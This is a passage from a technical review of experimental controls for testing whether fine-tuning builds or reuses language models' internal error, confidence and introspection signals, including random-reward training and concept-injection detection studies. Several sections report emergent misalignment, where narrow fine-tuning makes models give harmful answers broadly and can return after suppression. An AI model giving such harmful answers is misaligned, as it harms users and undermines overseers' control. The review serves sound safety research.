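Kumaran and colleagues then used patching to locate the model's evaluation of its answer. They replaced the answer tokens with averages, so the model could no longer tell what it had answered. Its d′ for telling its right answers from its wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09, close to guessing. They restored the original activations one position and one layer at a time. Restoring only the newline after the answer, at layer 30, raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring some later positions did nothing, although probes could decode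 the verdict there. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information at that position.

Replacing only the newline's activation with an average had no effect, while replacing only that of the answer's last token sharply lowered d′. At layer 27, replacing both lowered d′ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 for the answer token alone. The model therefore holds the information at both tokens, and a researcher who removed only the newline's activation would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the information there. The newline may also carry some information about the answer itself, in which case the patch worked partly by letting later layers re-evaluate the answer.

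The two studies are therefore compatible. Interventions on an error signal changed the model's verdicts about its answers but did little to improve the answers. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found a similar pattern in another model. Directions in that model's activations that tracked the spread of its answer probabilities also tracked its stated confidence. Steering along these directions changed how often the model delegated questions, while removing them had weaker and less consistent effects. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) adds that stated confidence predicted when models would decline to answer, even after recalibration.

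These experiments used instruction-tuned models, so they show that a tuned model can use an internal uncertainty signal but not where the signal came from. Copying the newline activation from the base model into the tuned model would test the signal's origin directly, as Du and colleagues did for true and false statements.

### Removing the signal before training

The most direct test would remove the older signal from the starting checkpoint, run the same fine-tuning, and see whether the gain still appears. The gain should shrink or arrive much later if training normally works by using that signal, but should be about as large as before if training builds a new signal from the labels. No published study appears to have run this test for an error or uncertainty signal.

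The experiment needs at least three training runs with the same data. One is ordinary fine-tuning. In another, the researcher removes the signal's directions from the activations at every step of training and again at test time. The third removes the same number of random directions, to measure the damage that any removal does. Each gain should be the score after training minus the score before it under the same removal. The share of the gain that depends on the older signal is then

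1 − (gain without the signal) / (gain without random directions).

If ordinary training raises AUROC by 0.20, training with random directions removed raises it by 0.19, and training with the signal removed raises it by 0.05, then the share of the gain lost by removing the signal is 1 − 0.05/0.19, or about 74%. All three models should judge the same written answers.

#### The same design for another behaviour

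Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran this kind of experiment on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf asked whether the training uses a representation of character that the model already has.

To find that representation, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because only the prompts differed, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. This gave a small set of directions, which he fixed before any fine-tuning.

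Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the character directions throughout training reduced the rate to 0.0%, while removing random directions instead gave 27.5%. Adding the character directions to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are strong evidence that the fine-tuning relied on a representation the model already had. However, the model had already been post-trained, so the representation may not date from pretraining.

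Nadaf also removed the directions after normal fine-tuning, which cut misalignment by only 36%. Removal after training may therefore understate how much the training depended on the older structure. Most interventions on tuned models are made after training.

Removing the directions stopped the model from learning even the narrow bad advice it was trained on, so the removal may have left it unable to represent a bad adviser at all. An error-detection experiment could have a similar problem, because the directions that predict errors may also encode the question's topic. A model without topic information can't learn that it does badly on history, so the gain would disappear whether training normally uses an older signal or builds a new one. The researcher could reduce this problem by finding the error direction from right and wrong answers within one topic, and by adding a fourth run that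 removes only topic directions.

#### Checking that the signal has gone

Removal can fail without the researcher noticing. Nadaf tried editing the directions out of a fine-tuned model's weights, then found that about 97% of the structure had re-formed inside the space he had cleared. After any removal, the researcher should fit new probes to the edited model, including one that can combine activations, and check that none does better than a predictor that sees only the question.

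Training would be a worse way to remove the signal than editing it out. Saxe and Sclocchi (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The networks quickly stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules faded much more slowly. A model trained to state the same confidence every time could likewise keep its error signal, and later fine-tuning could use it again.

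A gain that survives removal of the older signal is also hard to interpret. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised selected internal features during fine-tuning, which prevented emergent misalignment for one pass through the data. The misalignment returned with further passes, even when all the layers after the blocked one were frozen. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that fine-tuning could restore a behaviour that an edit to the weights had suppressed, although the edit itself remained. It did not trace whether the model had reused old circuits or built new ones.

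A model that has lost its older signal may find a substitute if it trains for long enough, even though ordinary training would have used the original, so the three runs should be compared throughout training and not only at the end. If the run without the signal needs ten times as many examples to reach the same AUROC, the older signal made learning much easier, even if it wasn't necessary.

The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that Park and colleagues tuned would be a good model for the first attempt because it is small, its weights are public, and its gain was large. After tuning, its d′ for judging whether it could answer a question was 1.02, compared with 0.68 for the much more accurate Gemini 3 Flash. The directions to remove would come from a frozen probe on the model as it was before Park and colleagues tuned it.

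## Training runs with uninformative or altered feedback

Removing an older signal before training tests how much fine-tuning depends on what the model already had. A placebo run tests how much it depends on the feedback. The researcher trains two copies of the starting checkpoint on the same questions, in the same format, with the same optimiser and number of steps. One copy gets the real labels or rewards, and the other gets labels or rewards that carry no information about the target. The amount that the feedback taught is then

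score after real training − score after placebo training

In an invented example, fine-tuning raises the AUROC of a model's stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.80, and the same training with shuffled right-and-wrong labels raises it to 0.70. The correct labels account for 0.10 of the 0.25 gain. The other 0.15 came from something the two runs share, perhaps practice in writing a readable number. The 0.10 is the difference between the two final scores, so an error in measuring the starting score does not affect it.

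### Removing the information and nothing else

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) shows how to build matched controls. Its main run trained a model on labels from a teacher model. Every control run used the same prompts, possible answers, number of examples, data order, optimiser and number of updates, and changed only the labels. The simplest control shuffled the teacher's labels at random. Another used the untuned model's preferred answers instead of the teacher's labels. The strictest kept the same mix of labels, matched them on how undecided the untuned model was about each prompt, and forced half of them to differ from the teacher's.

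For error detection, a stricter placebo would shuffle right and wrong labels only within each topic, as suggested earlier for probes. A model trained on those labels can still learn which topics it fails on, so any further gain from training on the true labels must come from something more specific than topic.

Noisy labels are not a placebo, even when they look useless. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic reward checkers, explain that random mistakes scale the learning signal by

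1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

If 40% of the rewards are flipped at random, the factor is 0.2, which is small but still points in the right direction. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions and to 75.9% with no flips, so the flipped run kept 95% of the gain. The model should learn nothing from the labels only when the factor is exactly 0, as it is after a full shuffle. Reversed labels have a factor of −1, so they contain all the original information with the sign changed.

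One placebo may not be enough. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents with reinforcement learning and added an extra task, in which the model learned to produce certain target strings. The researchers then replaced the strings with less and less meaningful ones:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| No extra task | 49.5% |
| Extra passes over the same data, no extra task | 48.9% |
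| Bare random words as targets | 61.5% |
| Random words in the correct format | 73.4% |
| True targets, shuffled | 76.0% |
| True targets | 69.3% |

The placebos show that neither the content of the true targets nor the extra computation contributed to the 20-point gain between the first and last rows. Comparing those two rows alone would make the true targets appear responsible for it. Having some new strings to learn helped, and a consistent format probably helped further, although the size of that further gain varied between evaluations.

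### Random rewards in mathematics training

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a large exception to the formula above, by which a model should learn nothing from rewards assigned by coin toss. The experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 get advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

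The starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correctly answered 49.4% of the 500 competition-style problems in MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points after training with rewards for correct answers, and by 21.4 points when each answer had a 50% chance of being rewarded, whether or not it was correct. Correct feedback therefore accounts for 7.7 points of the gain, and crediting it with all 29.1 would overstate its contribution almost fourfold. Even the 7.7 is uncertain by a few points, because with 500 questions the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.7.

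Runs that rewarded answers with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1% eventually improved by similar amounts, though at different speeds. When the probability was zero, nothing changed, because all the advantages were zero.

Much of the gain came from something the model already did. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues got 70% of the gain from random rewards, or 15.0 points, without any training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python".

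The effect generalized poorly. The same opening sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, and most Llama and OLMo 2 models did not improve or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

### Where the placebo gain comes from

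Shao and colleagues blame a detail of GRPO called clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and suppose that the limit is 20% either way. For a rewarded answer, the training objective contains min(ρ, 1.2), so there is no benefit in raising the probability by more than 20%. For a penalised answer it contains −max(ρ, 0.8). Random rewards make the two equally common, so on average the model is maximising something proportional to

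min(ρ, 1.2) − max(ρ, 0.8)

This is zero when ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Training pushes a token's probability back up when ρ falls below 0.8 and back down when ρ rises above 1.2. But a token that started with a probability of 0.9 can never rise by 20%, because that would take it past 1, so only the upward push can apply to it. Clipping therefore preserves behavior that was already very likely, which for this model included writing code. When the researchers switched clipping off, the improvement did not appear within 650 steps, though other runs without clipping sometimes improved by chance. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping bias as the explanation, whereas the earlier version left the exact mechanism open.

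*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the bias is too small to account for the gains and that the strength of the starting model matters more. A strong model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer chances to reinforce one. This explains well why random rewards do less damage to strong models, but less clearly why they should improve those models. As Shao and colleagues point out, if most rewarded answers are correct, then so are most penalised ones.

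Contamination is the other main candidate explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%, so Qwen had almost certainly seen many of them. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) followed up by examining the network's internals and concluded that random rewards activate memorised answers. However, its tests treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion.

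Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most had underreported the starting model's accuracy. Standard prompts, recommended sampling settings and better extraction of the final answer would have raised that accuracy, in some cases above the reported accuracy after training. If that is right, the gains of 29.1 and 21.4 points are both too large by the same amount, and the 7.7-point difference between them is unaffected.

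These explanations differ on what caused the placebo gain, but none implies that random rewards taught the model which answers were right. The dispute therefore does not affect the estimate of what correct feedback added, though it does affect how far the result extends. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the effect of random rewards depends on the training questions. Training on a narrow set of mathematics problems can concentrate the model on answers it already favours, which raises accuracy if those answers are usually right. With a broad mixture of prompts, random rewards strengthen many kinds of behaviour, the model's output becomes more random, and its abilities decline. A placebo run that used different questions from the real run would therefore not be a valid control for it.

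### Reachability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, turn the anomaly into a measuring instrument. They ask how far a model can improve with training that never consults the answer key, and call this its reachability:

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup over A in F of E_U[ J(A_B(θ₀; U)) ]

Here θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, J is a checkpoint's score on the task, and B is the training budget. F is the set of training procedures the researcher allows, A is one of them, and U is the randomness in a run. Reachability is the best average score any allowed procedure can achieve within the budget. The room for improvement is reachability minus the starting score J(θ₀). Training with random rewards is one of the allowed procedures, so its average gain is a lower limit on the room for improvement.

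Random rewards provably carry no information about correctness. If coin tosses determine the rewards, replacing the answer key with a different one would leave the whole run unchanged. The proof fails if anyone uses the key to choose when to stop or which run to keep. The average over runs is therefore a fair placebo score, unlike the score of the best run.

Their main experiment separates the effect of the learner from that of its training data. They took two checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of the first pretraining stage and one from five billion tokens into the next stage, which has more mathematics and other curated text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same rewards, 16 times for each combination.

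| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. Both learners had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the account in *Exploration vs Exploitation* cannot explain this difference. Memorised test questions are also an unlikely cause, because the problems were new.

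Gains varied widely between these runs, which the averages don't show. In the second row, the 16 runs gained 72 points in total. One run gained 66.5 points, and the other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 each. A researcher who did only one placebo run would most likely have concluded that random rewards have no effect.

Instructions in the prompt also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers replaced each arithmetic question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A model can apparently improve at a task without training on any solvable questions, because the prompt keeps eliciting the relevant behaviour.

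The placebo gain changed sharply during pretraining. Very early, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of the first stage, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3, so nearly all the gain came from correct feedback. Five billion tokens later, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, though most of that gain came from four of the eight runs. The increase did not last, and the average effect of random rewards exceeded 10 points at only three of twelve second-stage checkpoints, ranging from −11.8 to +26.8.

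Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that each scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Current performance can therefore be a poor predictor of what a short period of training will bring out. Mao and colleagues connect this to V-information, since training can make an answer easier to extract without adding information about it. The comparison does not isolate dormant ability, because the models also learn from correct rewards, and best runs exaggerate typical results.

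All the results on random rewards so far measure accuracy, mostly in mathematics, and not whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They still give a reason to expect placebo effects on error signals, in either direction. If random rewards on a narrow set of questions concentrate the model's answers, they will also make its outputs more consistent, including on questions it gets wrong. An error score based on repeated sampling could then get worse even though the model received no feedback about errors.

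### Placebos for confidence training

Placebo runs on actual confidence measures are rare. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) tuned Llama-3.3-70B using directions in its activations that track how ambiguous a question is. The control run used random directions instead. It also improved calibration over the untuned model on all three question sets, but the ambiguity directions did better on each. The ambiguity signal therefore contributed something, though comparing only with the untuned model would have overstated its effect. In a second control, which used the directions for steering instead of training, the ambiguity direction beat most of 20 random directions in some settings but not consistently.

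*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* used a more familiar placebo. It tuned Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often its sampled answers agreed, and trained a second copy on the same targets after shuffling them. On multiple-choice questions, the original model wrote "Answer: C", the properly tuned one wrote the letter in lower case followed by the text of the answer, and the shuffled one mostly wrote long explanations. Only 66 of the shuffled model's 498 replies contained a readable answer. The study sensibly used a different parser for each model, but an AUROC from 13% of the questions is hardly comparable with one from all of them. When the placebo's output format differs this much from the real run's, part of the apparent benefit of the true labels could come from output that is easier to parse.

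The AIME study used a short LoRA run to train a Llama base model on 1,000 labels. Repeating that run with the labels shuffled would also help show how much of the improvement came from practice in replying YES or NO.

Clay and colleagues raise another difficulty for teaching doubt by reinforcement learning. They rewarded models only for writing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B wrote it about 3.5% of the time before training and, after 40 steps without progress, learned to write it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned, because it wrote the quotation too rarely for training to reinforce it. Partial credit for getting close could overcome this. Small models that state near-maximum confidence almost every time may face the same obstacle. If a placebo run and a real run both fail to produce useful doubt, the model may never have expressed any doubt for the rewards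 to reinforce.

### Noticing an injected concept

The best controlled evidence that training can create a new kind of self-report comes from a different line of research, which tests whether models can detect changes to their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the test. The researcher first finds a direction for a concept, such as text in capitals, in the same way as for steering. The researcher then tells the model that a "thought" may be injected into its activations and asks whether it detects one. On some trials the researcher adds the direction while the model runs, and on the others changes nothing.

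Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the right layer and strength. A reply counted only if the model reported the injection before it wrote anything that gave the concept away, because otherwise it could infer from its own strange output that something was wrong. Lindsey also requires that the report come from an internal representation of the model's own state, but acknowledges that the experiments do not show this directly.

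The test avoids two problems with error signals. The researcher decides which trials have an injection, so the correct answers are the same for every checkpoint. The prompt is identical with and without an injection, so a model cannot succeed by recognising hard questions. However, the test is artificial, because nothing in normal use adds a vector to a model's activations.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) uses the test to find when in training the ability appears. The score is the detection rate on trials with an injection minus the false alarm rate on trials without one. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect something on about 40% of trials of both kinds, so its answers gave no information about whether an injection had occurred. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms were still high after supervised fine-tuning. They fell to about zero after DPO, which trains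 on pairs of better and worse answers, while the model still detected some real injections.

#### Shuffled and reversed preferences

The order of those stages can't show that DPO caused the change, so Macar and colleagues ran their own training. In each run, they started from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and trained a LoRA adapter with one pass through 5,000 preference pairs.

| Training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate (points) |
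|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | −11.5 |
| DPO, correct preferences | +14.4 |
| DPO, shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO, reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers | −13.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the worse answers | −16.2 |

The shuffled run is a proper placebo, and its score is indistinguishable from zero. The run with correct preferences scored 13.8 points higher. The shuffled run still scored 12.1 points above the starting checkpoint, almost half of the full 25.9-point gain, so much of the improvement came from training of this kind rather than from which answer in each pair was marked as better. But that training only raised the score from negative to about zero, which means no discrimination, and the model needed the correct preferences to get above zero.

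The negative starting score is odd because it means the model reported an injection more often when there wasn't one. The grading may explain this. The language model that judged the replies had to count incoherent ones as failures to detect, and a strong injection can make a model incoherent. A model that answered yes at random would then have fewer yes answers counted on trials with an injection than on trials without one.

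Reversing the preferences made the score worse than doing nothing, as expected if the direction of the preference matters. This makes the shuffled result more convincing.

Surprisingly, the models learned to notice injections from ordinary post-training data, which paired good and bad answers to everyday requests. Training on any one subject area produced some detection, from 3.8 to 14.9 points, and no subject was necessary. DPO applied directly to the base model also worked, with a score of 8.4, so the supervised stage was not essential. Replacing DPO with a simpler loss that also contrasts the two answers gave 14.3. Macar and colleagues conclude that the ability comes from the contrast, but they didn't find out how.

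Their study of the network's internals suggests that post-training may have built a default denial that a disturbance can switch off. In the tuned Gemma model, a group of late features, which they call gates, pushes the model towards answering "No". These features are most active when there is no injection, and almost any injection suppresses them. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into a run without an injection, the model claimed to detect something up to 25.1% of the time. The main gate responds much more weakly to injections in the base model. A default denial of this kind would be a real new mechanism, but a less impressive one than inspecting one's own thoughts.

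#### One vector and a large gain

Macar and colleagues also found that the tuned model detects far less than it could. They trained a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to one layer's output on every run, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. On the new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 points, and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose by 54.7 points. There were still no false alarms.

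A fixed vector is the same on both kinds of trial, so the information that distinguishes them must already be in the rest of the network. The vector can only shift the network into a state in which that information affects the answer. The vector also helped when the injection came at a later layer than the vector, which fits this reading. This is good evidence that the tuned model had capacity it was not using, but weaker evidence about the base model, because the vector acted on a network that already had the gates. Training the same kind of vector on the base model would show whether preference training had built the capacity or only part of the route to the answer.

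Post-training seems to create the ability to detect injected thoughts, but it also suppresses that ability. Removing the direction that makes the tuned Gemma model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts apparently also teaches it to deny noticing injected ones. A low detection rate after post-training could therefore reflect reluctance to report, just as a missing confidence number could reflect a formatting habit.

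#### Base models that can point to the injection

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that base models lack the ability. It tracked a 32-billion-parameter model through pretraining, asking the model where an injection was rather than whether there was one. Very early, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe found the location 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, exactly chance. By the end of pretraining, with no post-training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

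A probe could recover information about the disturbance even before training began. It scored 37.2% on the network with random weights, compared with 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. A disturbance added to one place in a network leaves traces in the layers above it, whatever the weights are. Pretraining took much longer to teach the model to turn those traces into an answer than to make them easy for a probe to find.

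*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also found that untuned models could locate injections more often than the 20% expected by chance once they had two to three billion parameters. Those scores are optimistic because the researchers report each model's result at its best layer and injection strength.

The two findings about base models can both be right. Asking where an injection occurred presupposes that there was one, so the model only has to compare positions. To report whether one occurred, it needs some baseline for its normal activations. A simple change of threshold can't account for the difference, since the base Gemma model answered yes on about 40% of all trials and had plenty of opportunity to do so more often on those with an injection. DPO therefore seems to have added something to the yes-or-no report, while the underlying trace of the injection was already present in the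 base model.

#### Direct training on the task

Researchers can also train models directly to report injected concepts. A first run on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model raised detection from 1.2% to 95% on concepts not in the training set. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) then trained seven instruction-tuned models with LoRA on 500 concepts and tested each on 121 new ones with five random seeds. The DeepSeek model averaged only 50.0% in these tests, which shows that a single run can be misleading. Detection rose from 0.6% to 85.5% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 7.9% to 95.5% in the 32-billion-parameter version. None of the models gave a false alarm on trials without an injection.

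The training data included random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, with "no" as the correct answer. The tuned Gemma 2 9B rejected 94% of such vectors in testing, so it had not just learned to report any disturbance. Detection depended on how closely a vector's direction matched those made by the training method. The model usually detected vectors from other methods when this cosine similarity was above about 0.6, and almost never when it was below.

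Part of the mechanism existed before the training. In the tuned model, the layers after the injection gradually turn many different concept vectors towards one shared direction, and the model reports an injection when that direction is present. A simple linear formula predicted the result almost as well in the original model as in the tuned one (cosine similarity of 0.79 versus 0.83). But the original model's version of the shared direction did not trigger a report when the researchers put it into the tuned model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the training redirected an existing process to a new readout, much as reasoning training gave an existing direction a new effect on backtracking.

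Building the report cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the LoRA add-on down to 90% kept detection at 100% but raised mathematics accuracy only to 33.2%. In an error-detection study, a drop this large would also change the set of errors to detect.

#### Reports of something unusual

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what these reports track. One of their controls applies the placebo idea to prompts. In earlier work, researchers had fitted a probe to a model's activations, used it to label sentences, and shown the model some of the labelled sentences as examples. The model then predicted the labels of new sentences, but it may have done so from the sentences' meaning rather than its own activations, because the labels followed meaning, such as whether someone had behaved badly. Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels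 used to fit the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, so a model that could read its own state should have been able to learn it, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

In a separate test, Singh and colleagues ran normal trials, injected trials, and trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model strongly towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection on the prompt-only trials too, even after instructions to distinguish them from injected ones. The models seem to detect that their state is unusual, not that someone has altered it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports similar evidence. When models detected an injection but named the wrong concept, their guesses were unrelated to the right one, and a hint in the prompt helped them name the concept much more than it helped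 them notice the injection. This criticism applies to models without special training for the task. The narrow detector that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained may be more specific, though a detector that only recognises vectors resembling its training data isn't a general monitor either.

The evidence is therefore strong that preference training created the informative yes-or-no report, which was uninformative beforehand and became informative only when the preferences were correct. The evidence that training created the information behind the report is weak, because a probe can partly find that information in a network that has never been trained. The result also transfers badly to error detection. A mechanism that reacts to unusual states can catch an injected vector, because ordinary text doesn't produce that kind of disturbance. But a wrong answer that the model gives every time involves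 an ordinary internal state, so the same mechanism would not be expected to react to it.

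## Baselines a reviewer should require

Macar and colleagues could estimate what correct preferences taught their model because they ran a shuffled control and scored every checkpoint on trials with the same right answers. Papers on error signals rarely do either. A reviewer can ask for both, along with six other baselines, roughly in this order of cost:

| Baseline | Rival explanation | Result that would defeat the claim |
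|---|---|---|
| Same readout on the starting checkpoint | The prompt, format or scoring method changed | The starting checkpoint scores as well as the tuned model |
| One common set of answers | Tuning changed which answers are wrong | The gain vanishes when both models judge the same answers |
| Best cheap readout on the starting checkpoint: a better prompt, temperature scaling, or a frozen probe given the same labels | The information was there and the first readout missed it | One of these matches the tuned model |
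| Text-only classifier and untrained network | The score reflects which questions are hard | Either one matches the tuned model |
| Base model, where available | Tuning repaired damage from earlier post-training | The base model scores as well as the tuned model |
| Questions unlike the training set | The model learned which topics it fails on | The gain disappears on new topics |
| Placebo run | Practice with the format, or training of any kind, was enough | The placebo gains as much as the real run |
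| Several training runs with paired intervals | One run was lucky | The interval for the difference includes zero |

Only the placebo and the repeated runs need more fine-tuning. Questions on new topics need new grading. The other baselines only require scoring existing models or fitting small classifiers.

### Giving the starting checkpoint a fair chance

Using the same readout means using the same prompt, chat template, token limit and answer parser for every model, and reporting the share of each model's replies that the parser can read. Even then, the readout may suit the tuned model better, so the authors should also look for the best low-compute way to use the starting checkpoint.

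Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter, though the task was planning rather than error detection. Qwen3-14B had to plan how to rearrange stacked blocks after the situation changed partway through, and a separate program checked each plan. Salas fine-tuned the model on 24 of its own successful plans. When it had to answer immediately, it solved 1 of 80 new problems before tuning and 57 afterwards. But the untuned model solved 30 of the 80 when Salas let it reason first, so the gain over its best mode was 27 problems rather than 56. The tuned model was also about 56 times faster than the reasoning mode, a large practical benefit, but much of the training's effect was to make an existing ability quicker to use.

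The base model matters for a similar reason. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* took confidence directions from base models and used them to change the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions in all three model families tested. Part of the base model's confidence signal therefore survived post-training, so a later gain over an overconfident chat model could come from recovering that signal. If the developer has not released the base model, researchers can't tell whether training recovered the signal or created it, and they should say so.

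### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the cheapest way to correct overconfidence. If the model gives option i a raw score, or logit, of zᵢ, the rescaled probability for a positive number T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model gives Sydney a logit of 3 and Canberra a logit of 1. At temperature T = 1, the probability of Sydney is 0.88, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.73. Researchers choose the T that minimises the average −log p of the correct answers on a set of labelled questions.

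A paper should report AUROC both before and after temperature scaling, because scaling can change which of two answers has the higher confidence when questions have more than two options. Suppose one question has logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 2.4 and 0 for two plausible options and very low values for the others. The confidences are 0.95 and 0.92 at T = 1, but 0.71 and 0.77 at T = 2. With only two options per question, the order stays the same at any temperature, so AUROC doesn't change.

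The questions used to fit T also matter. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, compared temperature scaling with their own fine-tuning method, which pushes the model towards more spread-out predictions while still requiring it to fit the training data. They used the same four models as *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* and tested them on multiple-choice questions. They either fitted both methods on similar questions or fitted them on a general instruction dataset. The table shows calibration error:

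| Model | Uncorrected | Scaling, similar questions | Fine-tuning, similar questions | Scaling, general data | Fine-tuning, general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 2.2% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 10.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 11.2% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 25.3% | 27.4% | 8.2% |

With data from similar questions, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, T, beat fine-tuning for all four models. With general data, fine-tuning won for three of the four, and temperature scaling made two of the models worse than they were with no adjustment. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons can make either method look better, so a reviewer should ask for both, with T fitted on the same labels used for fine-tuning.

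The study also shows how much a baseline's results depend on who tunes it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reported errors of 2.4% to 6.5% after fine-tuning these models. When Jin and colleagues ran that paper's method as a competitor, its error was about 24% on every model, even on similar questions. In a separate test on open-ended questions, adjusting one of the method's settings for each model cut its average error from 13.3% to 11.1%. It's hard to know which set-up was fairer, but a reviewer can check that the baselines got as much tuning as the new method.

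### Fitting the probes alike

Frozen probes can also give misleading comparisons when their training differs in small ways. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether certain internal features of image classifiers predicted errors better than the classifier's confidence did. To create a case with a known answer, they replaced the real right-or-wrong labels with random labels whose probabilities depended only on the confidence, so the extra features could add no information. A small neural-network probe still showed a gain from those features in 308 of 600 comparisons, while a linear probe showed none.

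The false gain arose because the software kept the version of each probe with the best accuracy, while Liang and colleagues scored the probes by log loss. For the confidence-only probe, accuracy picked a version trained for 18 passes through the data on average, while log loss would have picked one trained for 56. The baseline was therefore undertrained, which made the probe with extra features look better. Replacing the features with random noise also produced false gains. When Liang and colleagues chose versions by log loss, every false gain over the confidence-only probe disappeared.

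The corrected comparison then had the opposite problem, missing a weak real signal in all 40 trials where the researchers planted one. A permutation test found the signal in 21 of those trials. This test refits the probe many times after reassigning the features among images, with reassignments more likely when they fit the classifier's outputs, and checks whether the true assignment does better.

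The claim that training improved a representation usually rests on a small difference between two probes. Authors should choose and score their probes by the same metric. They should also run the comparison on labels that contain no extra information, to count false gains, and on a planted signal of known size, to see which gains it would miss.

### Why the training run is the unit of evidence

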